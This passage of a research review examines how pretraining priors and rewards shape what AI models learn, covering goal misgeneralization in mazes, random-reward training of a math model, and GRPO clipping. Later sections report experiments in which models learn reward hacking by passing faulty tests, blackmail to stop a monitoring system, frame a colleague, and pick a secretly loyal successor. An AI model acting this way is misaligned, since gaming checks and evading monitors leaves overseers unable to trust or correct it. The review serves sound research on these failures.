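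Merely seeing its rewards after training also helps an agent less than one might hope. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When researchers gave it a partner that deliberately went to the wrong places, it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own poor rewards the whole time. This shows that information about reward is not enough if the agent has never learned to act on it. It is not a fair test of Byrnes's claim that continuing reward corrects mistaken goals, since he means rewards that keep changing what the agent has learned.

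### The search for a direct test

None of these experiments tests whether priors matter more when an agent needs fewer rewards. That would require varying the prior and the number of reward signals independently, then measuring the agent's goals in new situations.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of mazes in which it was somewhere else. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal, reaching the corner rather than the cheese, until this share reached about 10%. The threshold was about the same in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

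They also proved that a small share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to teach the agent to seek the cheese. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a maze is 1. An agent that always heads for the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it is not. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the mazes, the agent's average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average reward can therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε.

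This result complicates the argument from priors. In a million mazes with α at 1%, the cheese would be away from the corner 10,000 times, and an ideal Bayesian would need only a few of those to work out the right goal. The slow learner gets plenty of evidence but hardly responds to it, because the mistake reduces its reward so little. An efficient learner that learned more from each of these mazes might do better, so sample efficiency could reduce the influence of the prior in this case.

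Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried using an automatic adversary to find mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, then training the agent on those more often. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, every version of this method taught the agent to go to the cheese. The best version worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, that version used the exact best possible score, which can rarely be calculated outside toy problems, and the method depends on the reward function being right in those rare levels.

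These experiments vary how often the rewards separate two goals, not how many rewards the agent gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did train some agents for substantially longer in the maze with the dish, which made them slightly more likely to learn the right goal. Their theorem doesn't account for inductive bias, since it shows only that training can end with the wrong goal, not how likely that is.

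The most direct support for the argument is theoretical. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a Bayesian learner trades off a policy's complexity against its regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best possible. In the theory that the paper extends, the learner favours the option with the lowest total of roughly

nG + λ ln n

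where n is the number of attempts seen, G is the regret and λ measures complexity. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.01 and a complexity of 5, while the ideal policy has no regret and a complexity of 20. With these made-up numbers, the learner prefers the simple policy until it has seen about 14,400 attempts. Before that, its preference for simplicity decides, and afterwards reward does.

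The paper also reports that agents in a small grid world improved in sudden steps, becoming more complex each time their regret fell. The forum post on simple goals describes a similar pattern, in which an agent rewarded for chopping trees first chopped every tree it could and only later learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow. In that case, further reward did replace a simple early goal. But the Bayesian result concerns how much evidence a learner has seen, and an efficient learner might pass through the same steps sooner. How the theory relates to ordinary network training is also an open problem.

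A short search of preprints found no experiment that varied the prior and the number of rewards independently and measured goals in new situations, though one may exist elsewhere. Brown and Young's mazes would suit such a test. Researchers could use the first stage to give agents different priors, then train them on the same second goal with a distractor that separates colour from shape. They would train some agents with a slow learning algorithm and others with a fast one, stopping each at the same level of skill. If the argument from priors is right, the fast learners' choices between new objects should depend more on their first stage than the slow learners' choices do. If the fast learners need fewer rewards because they learn more from each one, the first stage should affect both groups' choices about equally.

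## What reward changes in a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model starts with many habits that its first rewards can strengthen, whereas a maze agent that starts from random weights has almost none. Researchers have tested how much those habits matter by replacing the reward with worse ones, down to a coin flip, and checking what the model still learns. Others have kept the reward the same and changed the model's instructions or the text it learned from beforehand. These later experiments are closer to measuring motives, because they test how the model behaves in situations that have little to do with its training tasks, while the coin-flip experiments measure skill at mathematics.

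### Training on coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen specialised for mathematics, with several rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 advanced problems. The table gives its gain after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
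|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one problem in the training set | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

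Rewarding wrong answers may still reward sound reasoning. Shao and colleagues kept the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded attempts that matched that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, and that an attempt needed much sound reasoning to reach one.

A model trained on one problem still receives many rewards, because it attempts the problem over and over. But those rewards carry little information beyond how to solve that problem, so a gain of 26 points across 500 other problems must come mostly from abilities the model already had.

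One of these abilities was writing Python code and then making up its output, since the model couldn't run the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the answers it reasoned out in words. Most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% within 15 steps, and the coin flip eventually raised it to 95.6%.

If the model's accuracy on answers with code and its accuracy on answers without code had each stayed constant, the switch to code would have raised its score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain from coin-flip rewards. Shao and colleagues also got a 15-point gain without training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python.

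The model's habit of writing Python explains only part of the gains. Rewarding the required format only in answers without Python removed the gain, but rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still improved performance on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers under this restriction also still improved performance. Without the restriction, the model trained on correct rewards used more code at first, then gradually less as it got better at solving problems in words.

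The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it, getting 61.5% right compared with 39.9% with code. Rewards for correct answers, and even for wrong ones, made this model use less code. The same kind of reward therefore increased code use in one model and reduced it in another, depending on how well code had worked for each.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2, model families from other developers, mostly did not improve when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and some of these models got worse. Shao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. That seems likely, but the families differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

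### Why the coin flips do not cancel out

Shao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, here 16. An attempt's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage doesn't depend on what the attempt contains, and it averages zero. The model's improvement therefore can't be explained by most rewarded attempts being correct, because most unrewarded attempts would be correct too, and GRPO trains the model away from those just as strongly.

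GRPO includes a safeguard that upsets this balance. In these experiments, the model wrote 1,024 attempts at a time, and the training process then updated its weights eight times before it wrote new ones. To stop the model from drifting too far from the version that wrote the attempts, GRPO maximises, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function returns ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A positive advantage stops pushing ρ up once it is above 1 + ε, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it is below 1 − ε.

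Suppose ε is 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 2%, clipping can cancel upward pushes once it reaches 2.4% and downward pushes once it reaches 1.6%. A token that starts at 90% cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping can cancel only downward pushes. Random rewards therefore make this token more likely on average, as they do any token that starts above about 83%. An algorithm can thus strengthen what a model already tends to do without learning anything from the rewards.

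To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to update the weights only once per batch, so that ρ did not change. Without clipping, coin flips no longer gave a reliable gain in 650 steps, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper limit on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping makes the model more confident in the answers it already favours, but that this alone does not improve its score. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so the Llama result is better evidence that these gains aren't specific to one company's pretraining. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell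 and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

It is therefore unclear how the effect works or how widely it occurs. But a random reward doesn't depend on whether the mathematics is good, so if it reliably improves a model, the improvement has to come from the model's prior and the training algorithm.

### Memorised answers and low starting scores

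The model's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

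Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards didn't reliably improve it, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers from memory.

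Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose questions were written after all the models' training data had been collected. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench as well, and the gain came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Memory can't easily explain that, but a tidier way of setting out solutions could.

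The starting score was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when given problems in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training was the model getting used to this format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao and colleagues, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt can also raise the score, in one case by 19.4 points, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed this and similar papers, argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since these require no training.

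By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies this idea by using random-reward training to find out what a model can already do.

Whether the model had memorised answers or learned a useful habit matters little for the argument from priors, since both came from pretraining. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out what a model learned in pretraining, and that a rising score doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. They are not evidence about goals, because a model that solves a problem in Python and one that solves it in words may have the same goal.

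These experiments also don't show what happens when rewards are few. If each step used one batch of 1,024 attempts, 300 steps produced about 307,000 rewards. In another run, Shao and colleagues marked only one attempt in a thousand as a success, or about one per step, and the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. Having far fewer successes made little difference because none of them contained information about mathematics. The prior can determine what a model learns from hundreds of thousands of rewards if the rewards are uninformative enough.

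### The same cheating with and without permission

Experiments on cheating bear more directly on goals. A model trained on coding tasks with faulty tests can learn reward hacking, which here means passing the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned this also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, though training rewarded neither. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not develop the other behaviours.

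Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so the model had to cheat to pass. They ran the training five times with ordinary instructions and five times with inoculation, telling the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was fine in this case.

Jose and Stastny then looked for bad behaviour elsewhere. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour in a wide range of conversations. They combined the results into one score, with higher numbers meaning worse behaviour.

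The models trained with ordinary instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. Their behaviour in the other tests got worse as they learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such change. The inoculated models also cheated, but scored about the same as those that never learned to.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the model had already learned from people's writing what sort of character cheats, and that the instructions changed what cheating implied. Neither the reward function nor the model's prior can explain the difference on its own, because both groups started from the same model and the same reward function rewarded the same behaviour in both.

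Bayes' rule can illustrate this roughly, with invented numbers. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the model will act as an honest assistant rather than a dishonest one. If the instructions don't permit cheating, and a dishonest assistant is nine times as likely to cheat, each rewarded act of cheating multiplies the odds of dishonesty by nine. After four such acts, the odds favour dishonesty by about 6.6 to 1. If the instructions do permit cheating, both assistants would cheat, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. One sentence of instructions could therefore change which goals a reward favours.

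This experiment is more relevant to the number of rewards than the coin flips are. Training lasted 24 steps with a batch size of four, roughly one pass through the problems. GRPO needs several attempts at each problem, so the model received many more rewards than a person would need, but far fewer than in the mathematics experiments. Rewards on a narrow task changed the model's behaviour broadly and quickly. However, Jose and Stastny did not compare faster and slower learners, so their experiment doesn't show that efficiency increases the prior's influence.

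The benefit of permission is not fully established. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. A model might also learn to behave badly only in contexts that resemble its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide bad behaviour, so that it appears only in such contexts. If so, permission would change when the behaviour appears, not whether the model has learned it.

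### Documents that failed to give permission

Developers can't add a sentence to every prompt in a model's later training, so Jose and Stastny tried to change the model's prior instead. They generated about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, and trained the model on these before reinforcement learning.

By ordinary measures this worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to its view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating when it saw examples. But after the same reinforcement learning, it behaved worse in all four of its runs than the models without the documents did in any of their five. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so this separation would have a probability of about 0.008 by chance, the lowest possible with nine runs.

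Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model somewhat more willing to disrupt its monitor. The difference after reinforcement learning remained when Jose and Stastny excluded the test of monitor disruption. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour instead of breaking it.

A second experiment used documents written to connect reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models trained on these documents adopted the views after learning to reward hack. Training on documents could therefore create a new link that influenced what models later learned from reward, but it failed to remove an old one.

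*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares the two methods in a different setting and also finds that prompts generally work better than documents. Its models behaved worse when the questions included extra formatting instructions like those used in training. This effect was large in untreated models, noticeable in those trained on documents, and very small in those given the prompts.

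These results support one part of the argument from priors, because identical rewards led to different behaviour in models with different priors. But the model's stated opinions were a poor guide to how it would generalise from reward, so developers who try to give a model a good prior could believe they had succeeded and find out only after more training that they hadn't.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

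A model can pick up broad bad behaviour from supervised training, in which it copies given answers instead of trying things and receiving rewards. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate examples of insecure code that did not mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to prompts unrelated to code, including ones as ordinary as "I am bored". The same effect occurs after training on risky financial advice or bad advice about car maintenance.

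A model trained on examples of insecure code could fit them by learning to write such code while staying helpful otherwise, or by becoming generally harmful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer a model trained on bad financial advice towards the narrow behaviour by varying how its learning rate changed during training. None of the runs learned to give the advice as well while behaving much better elsewhere. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the general solution is easier for a model to reach and more stable than the narrow one. This looks like inductive bias, although how easily a model reaches a solution must also depend on its pretraining.

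Zhang and colleagues then checked how well the pretrained model predicted the damage. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness of its answers had an average correlation of 0.30 with the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions. The pretrained model's internal response to a question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation.

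Training one model on different narrow subjects led to clearly different patterns of bad answers, so the examples mattered as well as the prior.

One of their comparisons suggests that bad content isn't the only cause of the worse behaviour. They trained on either the most popular or the least popular answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The unpopular answers did more damage, but even the popular ones made the model's behaviour worse in general. Fine-tuning may partly have this effect by making the model forget its safety training, so that habits from pretraining return. In that case the prior would still shape the result, but the model would not have inferred from the examples what kind of assistant to be.

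The results show that training data can leave open whether a model learns something narrow or something broad, and that what it learns can be badly wrong even when every training example concerns one subject. They can't show how many rewards a model needs before its goals settle, because nobody gave these models rewards.

### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test the influence of pretraining is to change the text and retrain from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added millions of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved well in one model's added documents and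 badly in the other's.

The models answered 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In a typical question, an AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

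| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped as much in new situations as in the ones they covered, so the model had learned more than the specific answers they contained. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to new situations.

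All four models then received the same further training, imitating 2.15 million conversations and learning from 270,000 pairs of answers with the better one marked. When tested on the covered situations and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap between these two models was still 25 points, down from 36 before the further training.

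Tice and colleagues were surprised that the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. A worse prior therefore doesn't always lead to a worse model after training. They suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The safety examples in the models' later training mostly taught them to refuse dangerous or offensive requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Later training that covered those subjects might have reduced pretraining's influence much more. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of a similar method often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

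The questions also measure which of two written options a model picks, which may differ from what it would do as an agent. The later training did not include reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how many rewards would be needed to overcome the effect of pretraining. It does show that changing about 1% of the text can change which actions a model favours before it receives any reward. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers could test how many rewards are needed without training a new model from scratch each time.
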